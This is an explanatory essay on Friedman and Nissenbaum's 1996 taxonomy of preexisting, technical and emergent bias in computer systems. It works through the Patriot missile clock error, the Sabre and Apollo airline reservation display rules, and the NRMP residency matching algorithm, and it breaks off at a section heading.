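# Preexisting, Technical and Emergent Bias in Computer Systems

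## What the 1996 paper meant by bias, and its three kinds

In "Bias in Computer Systems", published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in July 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of unfair bias in computer systems: preexisting, technical and emergent. Friedman was then a computer scientist at Colby College in Maine, and Nissenbaum a philosopher at Princeton University. They sorted bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias is already present in society, or in the people who order and design a system, and passes from them into the software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery, or from the way designers solved a technical problem. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, usually some time after the designers have finished, because the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed.

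### Values that nobody specified

The concern behind the 1996 paper was about ten years old. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor observed that people may know well what goes into a computer and what comes out but have only a dim idea of the processing in between. A dishonest programmer can exploit this, like the one who had a bank's computer round off interest and pay the leftover fractions of a cent into his own account. A calculation can also grow too large for any human to check. The danger relevant to bias, which Moor called "invisible programming values", can arise without dishonesty or a very large calculation.

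He compared writing a program to building a house. Even the most detailed specification leaves some decisions to the builder, so many different houses would satisfy it. A programmer has even more to decide, because clients describe what they want in terms far removed from the details of a programming language. Each decision involves some judgement about what is important, and that judgement remains part of the finished program, where the person who runs it may never notice it.

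His main example was airline reservations, including American Airlines' Sabre system, which sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. More interestingly, he claimed that even a programmer who honestly sets out to write a neutral reservation service has to build values into it. The programmer does so in deciding whether to list the airlines alphabetically, whether to show more than one at a time, and whether to include a flight that leaves shortly before the hour the customer asked for.

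Sometimes the programmers do not notice either. Operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trained on a simulator that could produce a malfunction and the further malfunctions that followed from it. It could not produce two unrelated malfunctions at once, which is what the operators faced in the 1979 accident. As Moor put it, the omission was a programming decision, however unconscious.

If every program embeds values, then embedding a value cannot be a fault in itself. An alphabetical list of airlines favours those whose names begin with A, and in most settings nobody would mind. People who judge systems therefore need a way to tell which embedded values are unfair to somebody, and people who repair them need to know how those values got in. Friedman and Nissenbaum, who cite Moor among the people who had noticed the general problem, offered a definition of bias to help with judging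 systems and a classification by source to help with repairing them.

### How the authors worked

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems from fields including banking, commerce, education, medicine and law, picked out instances of bias, and described each by its source. They then generalised the descriptions into categories and adjusted these as they tested them on further instances. They knew most of the systems from published literature, so they depended on what other people had chosen to write up. This is a reasonable way to find out what sorts of bias occur, but it doesn't show how common each sort is, and it could easily miss a sort that nobody had yet described in print.

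Friedman and Nissenbaum presented early versions of the work at a conference on the social study of science in Gothenburg in August 1992 and at InterCHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in Amsterdam in April 1993. Friedman then helped to run a workshop on bias in computer systems in 1995. The workshop's organisers published the definition and the three kinds in brief in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), six months before the journal paper. Some of their examples differ from the journal paper's in ways that help to show where the categories meet.

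### Systematic and unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum write that bias in its most general sense means "slant", which may be harmless, as when a shopper passes over damaged fruit. They were interested only in morally serious bias, such as an employer's refusal to hire members of minorities. They call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when the system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns someone an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

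The paper's running example is a program that advises a lender on credit applications. Turning down people who consistently fail to pay their bills would not make the program biased, because a lender may reasonably want to avoid them. But suppose it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames. That is unfair, because a surname has no relevance to whether someone deserves credit, and systematic, because the program applies the penalty every time, so the program is biased.

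"Bias in Computer Systems" then removes one condition at a time. To remove "systematic", it describes a random glitch that alters a single credit record, which happens to belong to an applicant with an ethnic surname. Her rating falls, so she has suffered unfair discrimination and may be refused the loan. But the glitch could have struck anybody, and if it happened again, neither she nor others of her ethnicity would be especially likely to suffer from it. The system is therefore prone to error but not biased. Bias depends on who would lose if the same thing happened many times, so a single refusal can't establish it. The rejected applicant gets the same letter in either case, and to tell a glitch from a bias she would need to see many other people's results or the rule itself.

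Friedman and Nissenbaum take their example of an error that is systematic but not unfair from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a battery of Patriot missiles, an American air-defence system, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Friedman and Nissenbaum relied on *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), in which the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, explained the failure.

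After a Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and processed only what it found in that region of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into a number with a fractional part. Its registers, which held the numbers used in arithmetic, were only 24 bits long, so the conversion lost just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The loss was always in the same direction, so the error grew for as long as the system ran. The position of the range gate was wrong by roughly the clock error multiplied by the target's speed.

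| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target lay outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had corrected the software after Israeli data revealed the drift, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

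The error was highly regular, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it involves no unfairness. The software did not sort people on any grounds, appropriate or not, and nobody gained by the deaths at Dhahran, although soldiers who depended on a long-running battery did fare worse than those whose battery had just restarted. The example shows that the seriousness of a failure is a separate question from whether it involves bias, since this fault killed 28 people and a biased program may only irritate.

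The weakest point of the definition is the phrase "unreasonable or inappropriate". "Bias in Computer Systems" gives no theory of fairness to support it, and relies on readers to share its judgement about surnames and unpaid bills. That assumption is safe in those two cases but less safe for something like a home address, which may help a lender predict default and may also stand in for race.

### The statistician's bias

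Statisticians use the word "bias" without any moral judgement. Let θ be the true value of some quantity and T an estimate of it. The statistical bias of T is E[T] − θ, where E[T] is the average value of T over many repetitions of the estimate. An estimate that varies widely but is right on average has zero bias. The Patriot's clock after 100 hours had a bias of about minus a third of a second.

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the English word "bias" to the game of bowls, where it described the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. They think its bad name in statistics possibly began with Ronald Fisher, who used it for an estimate's systematic deviation from the true value. Both Fisher's sense and the 1996 sense exclude random error, so the glitch in the credit record is not bias in either. Only the 1996 sense requires unfairness,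 so a system can be biased in one sense but not the other.

Suppose that people with certain surnames default on loans more often because local employers will not hire them. A credit rating that used surnames could then be right on average for every group, and so have no statistical bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum could still call it biased if a surname is an inappropriate ground for refusing someone a loan, and repayment data cannot settle whether it is.

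Danks and London (2017) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that much of the trouble with the word "bias" is that some people use it as a plain description and others as a reproach. They propose to call any deviation from a standard a bias, and to say each time which standard they mean. The same thing may then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a program that helps allocate health care. If the present state of the population is unjust, the developers might deliberately give the program figures that describe the population as it ought to be, making it statistically biased so that it is morally unbiased. Danks and London point out that the law can force a similar choice when it forbids the use of some informative fact about a person. Developers must then either breach the legal standard by using the fact or depart from the statistical standard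 by leaving it out.

Two cases from *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) illustrate the same point with error rates. One program predicts the risk of prostate cancer and has a higher false positive rate for men than for women. Another predicts whether people convicted of a crime will commit another, and has a higher false positive rate for African Americans than for white people. Waters and Honenberger consider the same kind of inequality acceptable in the cancer program but unacceptable in the crime predictor. Under the 1996 definition, too, only the crime predictor would be a candidate for bias.

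Researchers still mix the two senses. Ghosh and Wilson selected 189 papers on bias in AI systems, chiefly bias concerning gender, race and other aspects of human identity, and found that 155 gave no working definition of the term beyond a mathematical or technical one. Weaker evidence comes from Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), who used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles by topic in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. In some abstracts, bias meant prejudice against social groups. In others it meant an adjustable number inside a neural network, which engineers tune to improve the network's performance, or a smooth distortion in images from older MRI scanners. These unrelated uses do not prove that anyone is confused, because the survey began with a search for the word "bias" and was bound to include them.

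### Preexisting bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a bias preexisting when it exists independently of the computer system, and usually before it. They divide it according to whose bias it is.

*Individual* bias comes from a person with a large say in the design, such as the client or the designer. In Friedman and colleagues' example, a client writes personal racial prejudices into the specification for loan-approval software. *Societal* bias comes from organisations, institutions such as the legal system, or the culture at large, as when assumptions about gender lead an industry to make educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls. They cite an experiment published by Huff and Cooper in 1987, which showed that designers sometimes unknowingly produce software better suited to males. One of the workshop's organisers bought a computer adventure game for his daughter and found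 that her choices of character were a male thief, a male magician or a male warrior.

Preexisting bias can enter a system through a deliberate instruction or despite the best of intentions. "Bias in Computer Systems" also gives the hypothetical example of a loan program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The program's bias is preexisting to the extent that it carries over the wish of clients or designers to avoid certain applicants because of stereotypes about their group, whether or not anyone involved would admit to that wish.

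Individual and societal bias are hard to separate in practice, since few clients form their prejudices on their own. The distinction still helps someone looking for bias in a system. A second reader might notice one client's prejudice in a specification because it stands out, but not a prejudice that the whole office shares, because it will look like common sense to everyone there.

### Technical bias

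Technical bias is unfairness that comes from a technical constraint or from how designers dealt with one, so it can occur even if nobody is prejudiced. Friedman and Nissenbaum list four sources of technical bias.

*Computer tools* have limits that can affect people unevenly. For example, a database that matches donated organs to patients could have room for only a few names on each screen. If busy staff tend to choose from the first screen, the same patients lose out each time. The screen size doesn't reflect anyone's view of who should live, but it makes the order of the names, which might otherwise be trivial, affect who gets an organ.

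A *decontextualized algorithm* is a procedure that fails to treat all groups fairly under all significant conditions. The paper's example is a program that schedules aircraft for take-off and, when several are ready in the same period, orders them alphabetically by airline name. Alphabetical order works very well in a telephone directory because it helps people find entries, but on a runway it sends the same airlines to the back of the queue every day. Moor also used an alphabetical list to show that a program can embed a value. The 1996 definition adds that the list becomes a bias when a place near the top is an advantage and alphabetical order doesn't justify giving it to anyone.

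*Random number generation* can introduce bias even when it is meant to make a choice fair. Computers produce most of their "random" numbers by calculation, and the calculation may be imperfect or the programmer may misuse the result. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of a lottery for a scarce drug in which a flaw in the generator favours people towards the end of the database. A common programming mistake has a similar effect. Suppose a generator gives each digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and a programmer uses it to choose among seven patients, numbered 0 to 6, by dividing the digit by seven and taking the remainder. Patient 0 wins on a 0 or a 7, patient 1 on a 1 or an 8, and patient 2 on a 2 or a 9, while each of the other four wins on only one digit. Three patients therefore have a two in ten chance, and four have a one in ten chance. Unlike the glitch in the credit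 record, this fault disadvantages the same people in every draw.

The remaining source is the *formalization of human constructs*. Computers cannot handle judgement, conversation and intuition as they are, so designers put numbers on qualities, divide continuous things into steps and write rules for what people do without rules. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is a legal expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice by applying if-then rules. It advises defendants on whether to accept a plea bargain, on the assumption that the law can be stated unambiguously and leaves no room for humane interpretation in context. Friedman and Nissenbaum do not say which defendants this harms. Presumably it harms those whose cases depend on a judge's or prosecutor's discretion, because the rules leave out discretion.

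### Emergent bias

Emergent bias arises when people use a system, usually some time after the design is complete. It occurs because the world has changed or because the system is now used by people it wasn't designed for. "Bias in Computer Systems" argues that user interfaces are especially prone to it, because designers fit an interface to the abilities and habits of the users they expect.

One source is *new societal knowledge* that the system cannot take in or that its maintainers do not add. The example is a medical expert system for AIDS patients with no mechanism for incorporating new discoveries about how to treat people with certain symptoms. Its advice might be as good as any doctor's on the day of its release, but it becomes outdated as medicine advances, which harms the patients whose treatment has changed.

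The other source is a *mismatch between users and system design*, which the 1996 paper divides into *different expertise* and *different values*. Users may lack the expertise a system assumes, such as when a bank installs a cash machine that depends on written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. They may also have different values. For example, a school might use a program that teaches mathematics through a game rewarding competition and individual play, with children from a culture that discourages competition and prefers cooperation. Those children may understand the mathematics and still do badly at the game. Friedman and colleagues add that most word processors of the time were designed to resemble typewriters. This helped people who had used typewriters and disadvantaged people in countries where typewriters had never been common, particularly countries that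 do not write with an alphabet.

Like the cash machine, the punch-card voting system described in the workshop report relied on written instructions. Voters in the United States had to read long directions, and those with little education were more likely to spoil their ballots by skipping an office or choosing two candidates for it. Yet Friedman and colleagues class the voting cards as technical bias, while the journal paper classes the cash machine as emergent. The difference is probably due to what the designers could expect. An electorate always includes people with little schooling, so the voting system was unfair to some of its intended users from the start, whereas the cash machine was used by a population other than the one its designers had in mind. Classifying a fault in this way requires knowing what the designers assumed, which they do not always record.

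A problem that comes from one of these sources is a bias only if it also meets Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition. According to GAO, the Patriot's designers meant it to operate in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. Its failure came from short registers and a change of use, the same origins that Friedman and Nissenbaum assign to technical and emergent bias, but it was not a case of bias. A single system may well have biases from several sources.

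### A system in use, and what its makers can see

Besides sorting bias into three kinds, the paper claims that bias is a property of a system in use. Friedman and Nissenbaum offer freedom from bias as a standard for judging "systems in use in society", and their definition concerns what happens to people, such as whether they get a loan, an organ or a place in the queue. The same cash machine, running the same program, can be unbiased in one neighbourhood and biased in another. So nobody can certify a program as free from bias once and for all. A certificate would have to name the users and the setting, and it would lapse when either changed.

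The other claim is that preexisting and technical bias can almost always be identified in a design when the system is created or first put to work, whereas emergent bias arises only in use. According to the paper, bias also lies in the use of a system, and the two claims are compatible if early identification is taken as a forecast. A reviewer who knows that the program subtracts points for certain surnames, and that a bank will use it on people with those surnames, can foresee the unfairness before anyone applies.

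"Bias in Computer Systems" gives no figures for "almost always". The claim is plausible for the programs it studied because their rules were written down and reviewers could read them. But it concerns what reviewers could find, which may be a good deal more than they do find. The gap in the Three Mile Island simulator was visible from the beginning, but Moor reports that its programmers did not fill it until shortly after the accident. Preexisting bias may be even harder to notice, since reviewers usually belong to the society it came from. The claim is still hopeful, because it implies that designers who look early enough can remove preexisting and technical bias before either does any harm. This supports the remedies the paper goes on to suggest.

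This account assumes that a person wrote the program's rules. A lender's programmer might write a line that rejects anyone with more than three missed payments in a year, and a colleague could read that line, question it and delete it. In a learned system, nobody writes that line. Developers collect examples, called training data, such as the records of several thousand past borrowers. A training procedure then gradually adjusts a large set of numbers in the program until its outputs match the records as closely as possible. The quantity the system learns to predict is its target, which is often a stand-in for what its users care about. A lender wants to know who will repay a loan over ten years, but the records may show only who missed a payment in the first twelve months. Whether an applicant's rating is lowered by a surname, or by a postcode that goes with the surname, then depends on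 the data and the target. A colleague can't check for this by reading a rule, because the finished program has several thousand or several billion numbers instead.

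## Airline reservation screens: Sabre and Apollo

Friedman and Nissenbaum begin their paper with Sabre and Apollo, the reservation systems that American Airlines and United Airlines supplied to travel agents. American had built Sabre with IBM to handle its own bookings. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the airline's staff had previously marked reservations with push-pins on seating charts, and that a booking could take up to three hours. Sabre, which started in 1960, cut this to a few minutes.

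In about 1976, American and United began to put terminals in travel agencies. They accepted a substantial loss to win agents over, and they listed other airlines' flights for free to make the terminals more attractive. This account comes from a proposal that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then regulated US airlines, published in the Federal Register (1984). By 1984, 90 per cent of travel agents' sales went through such systems, and the owners had begun to charge their competitors for a listing.

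### How a flight reached the screen

An agent typed in the customer's cities and preferred time. The system searched its database, picked out the reasonable options, ranked them and showed them one screen at a time. For trips with a change of planes, most systems first chose possible connecting cities and only then compared the flights through each. If the system left out the city where an airline's flights connected, that airline could lose the customer before the flights were ranked. The customer usually did not see the screen and relied on the agent to describe the choices.

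The ranking normally favoured nonstop flights, direct routes and short journeys, but a system's owner could add its own criteria. The Seventh Circuit's opinion on the federal rules for these systems, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), gives a hypothetical example. Frontier Airlines has a flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. A customer asks to leave around noon. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it treats Frontier's as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first. The screen still shows the true times, so a fairly alert agent would not be fooled. But several such devices together could push the better flight onto the next screen, which a busy agent might never check.

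Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote that a screen held two to five options. The Seventh Circuit put the number at eight flights, and the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) put it at about seven lines. These figures may well be consistent, since a journey with one change consists of two flights and probably took up at least two lines.

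Friedman and Nissenbaum add, citing a 1990 article in *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, that agents booked 90 per cent of their tickets from the first screen. Position did not necessarily cause all those bookings, because a good ranking puts the best flight first, and agents would often choose that flight from a list of any length. The Department of Transportation accepted this point but held that a flight near the top also attracts bookings merely because it is there. According to Sandvig and colleagues, American's own employees had also noticed that users tended to pick the first flight even when it was not the best answer to their query.

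Two companies controlled most of these screens. The Seventh Circuit put Sabre's share at 43 per cent of travel agencies, measured by revenue, and Apollo's at 27 per cent. GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) gives almost the same shares for 1988, 43.1 and 27.9 per cent, measured by the number of flight segments booked. In many regions a single system had more than half the market. Few agencies used more than one system, so most agents who relied on Sabre would not have seen an airline that stayed out of it.

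### Phoenix to London

The paper's main example concerns "on-line" flights. A journey is on-line if the passenger stays with one airline and interline if she changes airlines. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a traveller going from Phoenix to London who flies with American as far as New York. She can continue with American or British Airways, and either way she has to change planes and go through customs in New York. If everything else is equal, a system that gives priority to on-line flights will list the American flight to London above the British Airways one.

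British Airways cannot easily escape this disadvantage, because it flies few if any routes inside the United States and so has no flight of its own from Phoenix to offer her. The preference also works against a domestic airline that does not cross the Atlantic, which could take her only as far as New York.

In this example the preference only breaks a tie, but it could also place a journey below others that arrived hours later. Reno Air, a small airline, gave the Department of Transportation the example of a traveller who wanted to fly from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. Apollo listed 17 on-line connections before a journey that combined an American flight with a Reno Air one, even though that journey arrived earlier than all 17 and more than four hours earlier than nine of them. With two to five options on a screen, an agent would have found it on a screen from the fourth to the ninth.

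There is a reasonable case for giving same-airline connections some preference, since travellers usually like to stay with one airline. The Department answered that airlines normally time their own connecting flights to keep waits short. Ranking by total journey time therefore already puts most of these connections near the top. A separate preference changes the order mainly when the same-airline journey is slower, which is when travellers most need to see the alternative.

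The London example may not describe Sabre as it was when the paper appeared. Friedman and Nissenbaum relied on trade reports from 1988. According to the Department, no Sabre display used the on-line preference at the time of its 1992 rules. By 1997, all of Sabre's displays for travel within North America used it, but its display for overseas travel did not. An agent who searched Sabre for flights from Phoenix to London in those years would therefore probably not have encountered the preference.

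### Complaints, rules and ways round them

Travel agents and airlines without their own reservation systems complained to Congress, which asked the CAB and the Justice Department to investigate. Both began in 1982. In 1983 an association of travel agents petitioned the CAB for rules, followed by a group of 11 airlines including Pan American, and then by Continental.

Robert Crandall, the president of American, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues take the quotation from a 1996 book by Petzinger. Crandall probably said this in 1983, the year of the House Subcommittee on Aviation's three days of hearings on the reservation systems, *Review of airline deregulation and sunset of the Civil Aeronautics Board* (1983). The remark is a frank account of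 why American gave Sabre to travel agents, but not a good account of the system's origins, because Sabre had served the airline's own staff for more than a decade before agents received terminals.

The CAB's final rules, issued in July 1984, barred systems from selecting or ranking flights by the identity of the airline. They also required owners to tell anyone who asked which criteria the display used and how much weight each carried. United challenged the rules before the Seventh Circuit and lost. The rules still let owners bias their displays against certain foreign airlines, and British Airways objected to part of this exception in the same case. It could therefore be lawful to put those airlines at the kind of disadvantage described in the London example, even if the program identified them by name.

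According to GAO, the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the CAB, and the Justice Department both later reported that bias on the screen had almost disappeared. Open favouritism had, but the owners found other methods. The rules covered only a system's principal display, so some owners created biased secondary displays until the Department of Transportation got them to agree to stop. Owners could also choose criteria that mentioned no airline but suited their own routes. One was the on-line preference, which suited the owners because they were large airlines that channelled passengers through their own hubs.

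When the Department reviewed the rules in 1991 and 1992, it decided not to prohibit the preference. Travellers generally liked on-line journeys, no US airline had asked for a ban, and every system had at least one display without the preference. A complaint from Frontier helped persuade the Department to reverse its position. At Denver, United's hub, Frontier's jets competed with the propeller aircraft of a commuter airline that sold seats under United's code. Apollo treated a connection between the commuter airline and United as on-line, and one between Frontier and United as interline. According to Frontier, its connections appeared so far down the list that many agents never learned of them.

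The 1997 rule required each system to offer at least one display without the preference, but that display did not have to be the default. Only Sabre had to build a new display, and it estimated the cost at $120,000.

The rule also dealt with a second complaint about Apollo, from Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express. Apollo gave great weight to how closely a departure matched the requested time and too little to the length of the journey, so it often listed slow connections above faster flights that made a stop but needed no change of plane. This helped United and US Airways, which owned much of Apollo and ran hubs. Alaska estimated that it could lose $15 million a year. From February 1998, a display had to either make significant use of total journey time or give flights without a change of plane priority over connections.

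All the US airlines that had controlled reservation systems then sold their stakes, the last of them in 2003. The Department of Transportation concluded in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* that the main reason for regulation no longer existed. It let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias on 31 July. It kept its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

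The United States reintroduced specific display rules in 2016, when the Department of Transportation prohibited airlines and ticket agents from biasing displays of several airlines' flights without disclosing the bias. The European Union's code of conduct for reservation systems, Regulation 80/2009, is stricter because it requires the principal display to be neutral.

### A bias the owner wanted

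Friedman and Nissenbaum classify the combination of the ranking and the small screen as technical bias. A screen that cannot hold all the options forces the system to show them a few at a time, so the order is very important. They consider any ranking that regularly puts certain airlines on later screens biased, whatever its designers intended. One merit of this approach is that a competitor can demonstrate the bias from the displays without proving anything about the owner's motives.

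Larger screens would have weakened the effect of the bias without removing its cause. American Airlines would still have wanted its flights listed first, because agents are most likely to book the first flight in a list. If Sabre's owner had had no flights to sell, some airline would still have come first on the small screens, but the owner would have had no reason to make it American.

By this test, the 30-minute penalty is better called preexisting bias. A client with a large say in the design wanted the bias, and the designers wrote it into the program. The small screen made the penalty more effective.

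The label "preexisting" is not a perfect fit. Nobody thinks it unfair for an airline's own ticket office to recommend the airline, so American's wish to sell its own seats was hardly a moral failing before Sabre reached the agencies. The wish became unfair when it shaped a list that agents relied on to compare all the airlines, and American controlled that list only because it had built the system. Before then, the wish was a bias only in the broad sense of a slant. The label still applies because the classification is by source, and the penalty came from what the owner wanted.

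The on-line preference is harder to classify. Alaska Airlines supported it in 1992, and a programmer with no stake in any airline might have chosen it as a rough guide to what travellers like. It would then be technical bias, a simple rule that works badly for some airlines. If an owner chose it because it favoured airlines with large hubs, it would be preexisting bias. The code would be the same in both cases, so evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere. The Department of Transportation once found such evidence in American's internal documents. American had asked for limits on other systems' use of journey time in ranking, and the documents showed that this criterion tended to push American's flights down the list.

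Other advantages for the owners fit the technical category much better. Three of the four systems in GAO's 1992 report shared computers and software with an owner's internal reservation system. An agent could confirm a seat on that owner's airline at once, but a request to another airline had to pass through communication lines and translation software, and the reply could take hours. This would have favoured the owner even if nobody had planned it. But some of the differences were choices, such as settings that defaulted to the owner's airline unless the agent typed another.

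To illustrate emergent bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a system designed for a group of airlines that all serve national routes, and suppose that its preference for on-line flights causes no systematic unfairness there. If the system is then extended to international airlines, the same preference puts them at a disadvantage, so the bias emerges from a change of use. The example illustrates the concept clearly, but it is a poor guide to Sabre and Apollo because it assumes away the owner's motive. It also works only if the national airlines have networks of similar reach. The preference harmed Frontier and Reno Air even though they flew within the United States.

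How the bias is classified affects the remedy. To avoid technical bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum advise designers to envision their algorithms and interfaces in use. American's employees had already done so. They knew how travel agents read the list, and they called their work on it "screen science". More foresight would only have helped them serve their employer better. Travel agents could not easily correct the problem either, because they had little time and changing systems was difficult.

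When the client wants the bias, somebody else has to restrain the client or remove the motive. The CAB tried to restrain the owners with rules, and they turned to criteria that named no airline. Republic Airlines and two other companies had asked the CAB to consider making airlines sell their systems or move them into separate subsidiaries, but it thought that rules would be enough. The rules did not end the financial advantage of owning a system. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation found that, after the 1984 rules, the owners' airline revenues were still at least 9 per cent higher than they would have been without the systems. The cause was uncertain, but the Department suspected the shared computers. Its *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988) also discusses a "halo effect", the extra business an airline gains from its relationship with the agents who use its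 system.

The later sale of the systems removed the owners' reason to favour their own flights, but airlines still had reason to want first place on the screen. When the Department of Transportation ended the rules in 2004, it thought a system might still distort competition between airlines, but only by selling them bias.

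## Matching medical graduates to hospitals

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which Friedman and Nissenbaum also examined, is a clearinghouse that places new doctors in their first hospital posts in the United States. Unlike an airline that owned a reservation system and had its own flights to sell, the NRMP has no posts of its own to promote. Critics still accused it of favouring hospitals over students, handicapping married couples and leaving rural hospitals short of doctors. Friedman and Nissenbaum judged that the first charge described a preexisting bias, the second an emergent bias, and the third no bias.

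### Why the match exists

American hospitals began to offer internships around 1900, and for decades they had more places than students to fill them. They competed by signing students up earlier and earlier. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) reports that by 1944 they were doing so two full years before the job began. The medical schools ended this by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a fixed date.

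Another problem took its place. Students with an offer from their third choice put off answering in case their second choice made an offer, and a hospital that received a late refusal might find its next candidates had accepted places elsewhere. Hospitals responded by shortening the deadline. Students had ten days to answer in 1945, but by 1949 hospitals would not guarantee them even 12 hours.

The medical associations then agreed to try a central procedure. After the interviews, students would rank hospitals, hospitals would rank students, and a central office would use the lists to assign placements. During a trial run for 1950–51, students noticed that the proposed method could put them at a disadvantage if they ranked hospitals honestly. It first matched students and hospitals that had ranked each other at the top, so a student who gave first place to an unattainable hospital might find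 the second choice already full, even if that hospital had ranked the student highly. The organisers replaced the method before the first real match, in 1951–52, but did not widely publish the details of the new one. Participation was voluntary, and over 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years.

### Stable matchings

Roth attributes this success to the new method producing stable matchings. A matching assigns each student to at most one residency program (a hospital's training scheme in a particular field) and gives no program more students than it has places. A student and a program *block* a matching if the student prefers that program to her own assignment and the program either has a vacancy it is willing to give her or prefers her to a student it has received. A matching is stable if no such pair exists and nobody has an assignment they consider unacceptable.

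In a voluntary system, a blocking pair has good reason to ignore the result and sign its own contract. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, report that some regions of Britain's National Health Service tried algorithms that produced unstable matchings, and that most of these algorithms failed.

In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching in a simple market, where every applicant wants one post and nobody's choice depends on anyone else's placement. One side of the market, say the programs, makes offers. Each program starts by making offers to its favourite students, one for each place it has. Each student holds on to the best offer she has received and rejects the rest. A program that is rejected makes an offer to the next student on its list, and a student may drop the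 offer she holds for a better one. When no program has another offer to make, the offers students hold become final. The result is stable because any student a program would have preferred has already turned down its offer for one she liked better.

By then the NRMP had been using its own method for ten years. The method compared the two sets of lists in rounds rather than simulating offers, but Roth proved that it reached the same result as Gale and Shapley's procedure when the programs make the offers.

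### Who makes the offers

Friedman and Nissenbaum reproduce an example that Kevin Jon Williams and two colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. Two programs have one place each, and the students' wishes conflict with the programs':

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student I | Program A | Program B |
| Student II | Program B | Program A |
| Program A | Student II | Student I |
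| Program B | Student I | Student II |

If the programs propose, A makes an offer to Student II and B makes one to Student I. Each student has only one offer and holds it, so the process ends after one round. Both programs get their first choice and both students get their second. If the students propose, Student I applies to A and Student II applies to B. Each program has only one applicant and accepts that applicant, so both students get their first choice and both programs get their second.

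Both matchings are stable. In the first, Student I would rather be at A, but A already has its top choice. In the second, A would rather have Student II, but she is already at her top choice.

The same pattern holds in every simple market. An outcome is *achievable* for a student if she gets it in at least one stable matching. Roth proved that when programs propose, every student gets her worst achievable outcome, while every program gets the best students it could have in any stable matching. When students propose, every student gets her best achievable outcome.

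Friedman and Nissenbaum considered the old algorithm biased because they saw no good reason to settle such conflicts in the hospitals' favour. They classified the bias as preexisting because the algorithm copied earlier hiring practice, in which hospitals made offers and students accepted or declined them.

This is a reasonable account of where the rule came from, but it doesn't show that the earlier practice was unfair. In the first year of the match, hospitals offered 10,414 posts to 5,681 students, and 84 per cent of the students got their first choice. Roth points out that every stable matching was rather good for students at that time. By 1976 there were 16,728 applicants for 16,112 posts, partly because graduates of foreign medical schools had joined, and applicants had more reason to care which stable matching they got. The rule had stayed the same while the market changed, which is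 how Friedman and Nissenbaum describe emergent bias.

The NRMP required strict rankings, so a hospital that saw no difference between two candidates still had to put one above the other. Roth showed that when people are indifferent between some of their options, there may be no pair of stable matchings where all the hospitals prefer one and all the students prefer the other. Some of the apparent conflict between the two sides could therefore be technical, a result of forcing people's judgements into a strict order. This is an example of what the 1996 paper calls the formalization of human constructs.

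In the example with two students, there are only two ways to fill both places, so the designer cannot avoid taking a side, except perhaps by tossing a coin. This resembles Moor's point about the honest programmer of an airline reservation service. But the NRMP could at least have told students which side it had taken. Elliott Peranson, the NRMP's mathematical consultant, acknowledged in a 1975 letter to Gale that the results were optimal for hospitals, according to the Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3*, a commentary sympathetic to Williams. The letter did not become public until 2007. After the 1981 article, according to the same commentary, the NRMP removed the detailed description of its algorithm from the materials it gave students.

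The NRMP also told students that they could do no better than to list their true preferences, which was not always correct. Suppose that the programs propose in the example above, but Student I lists only Program A. Program B cannot match with her, so it makes an offer to Student II, who prefers B and gives up A. Program A then makes an offer to Student I, and both students get their first choice. (The Sheriff of Sodium writes that Student I would go unmatched, but this overlooks B's offer to Student II.) Shortening a list is dangerous in practice, because a student who cuts one program too many gets no post, and she rarely knows enough about other people's lists to judge where to stop.

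### How many placements depended on it

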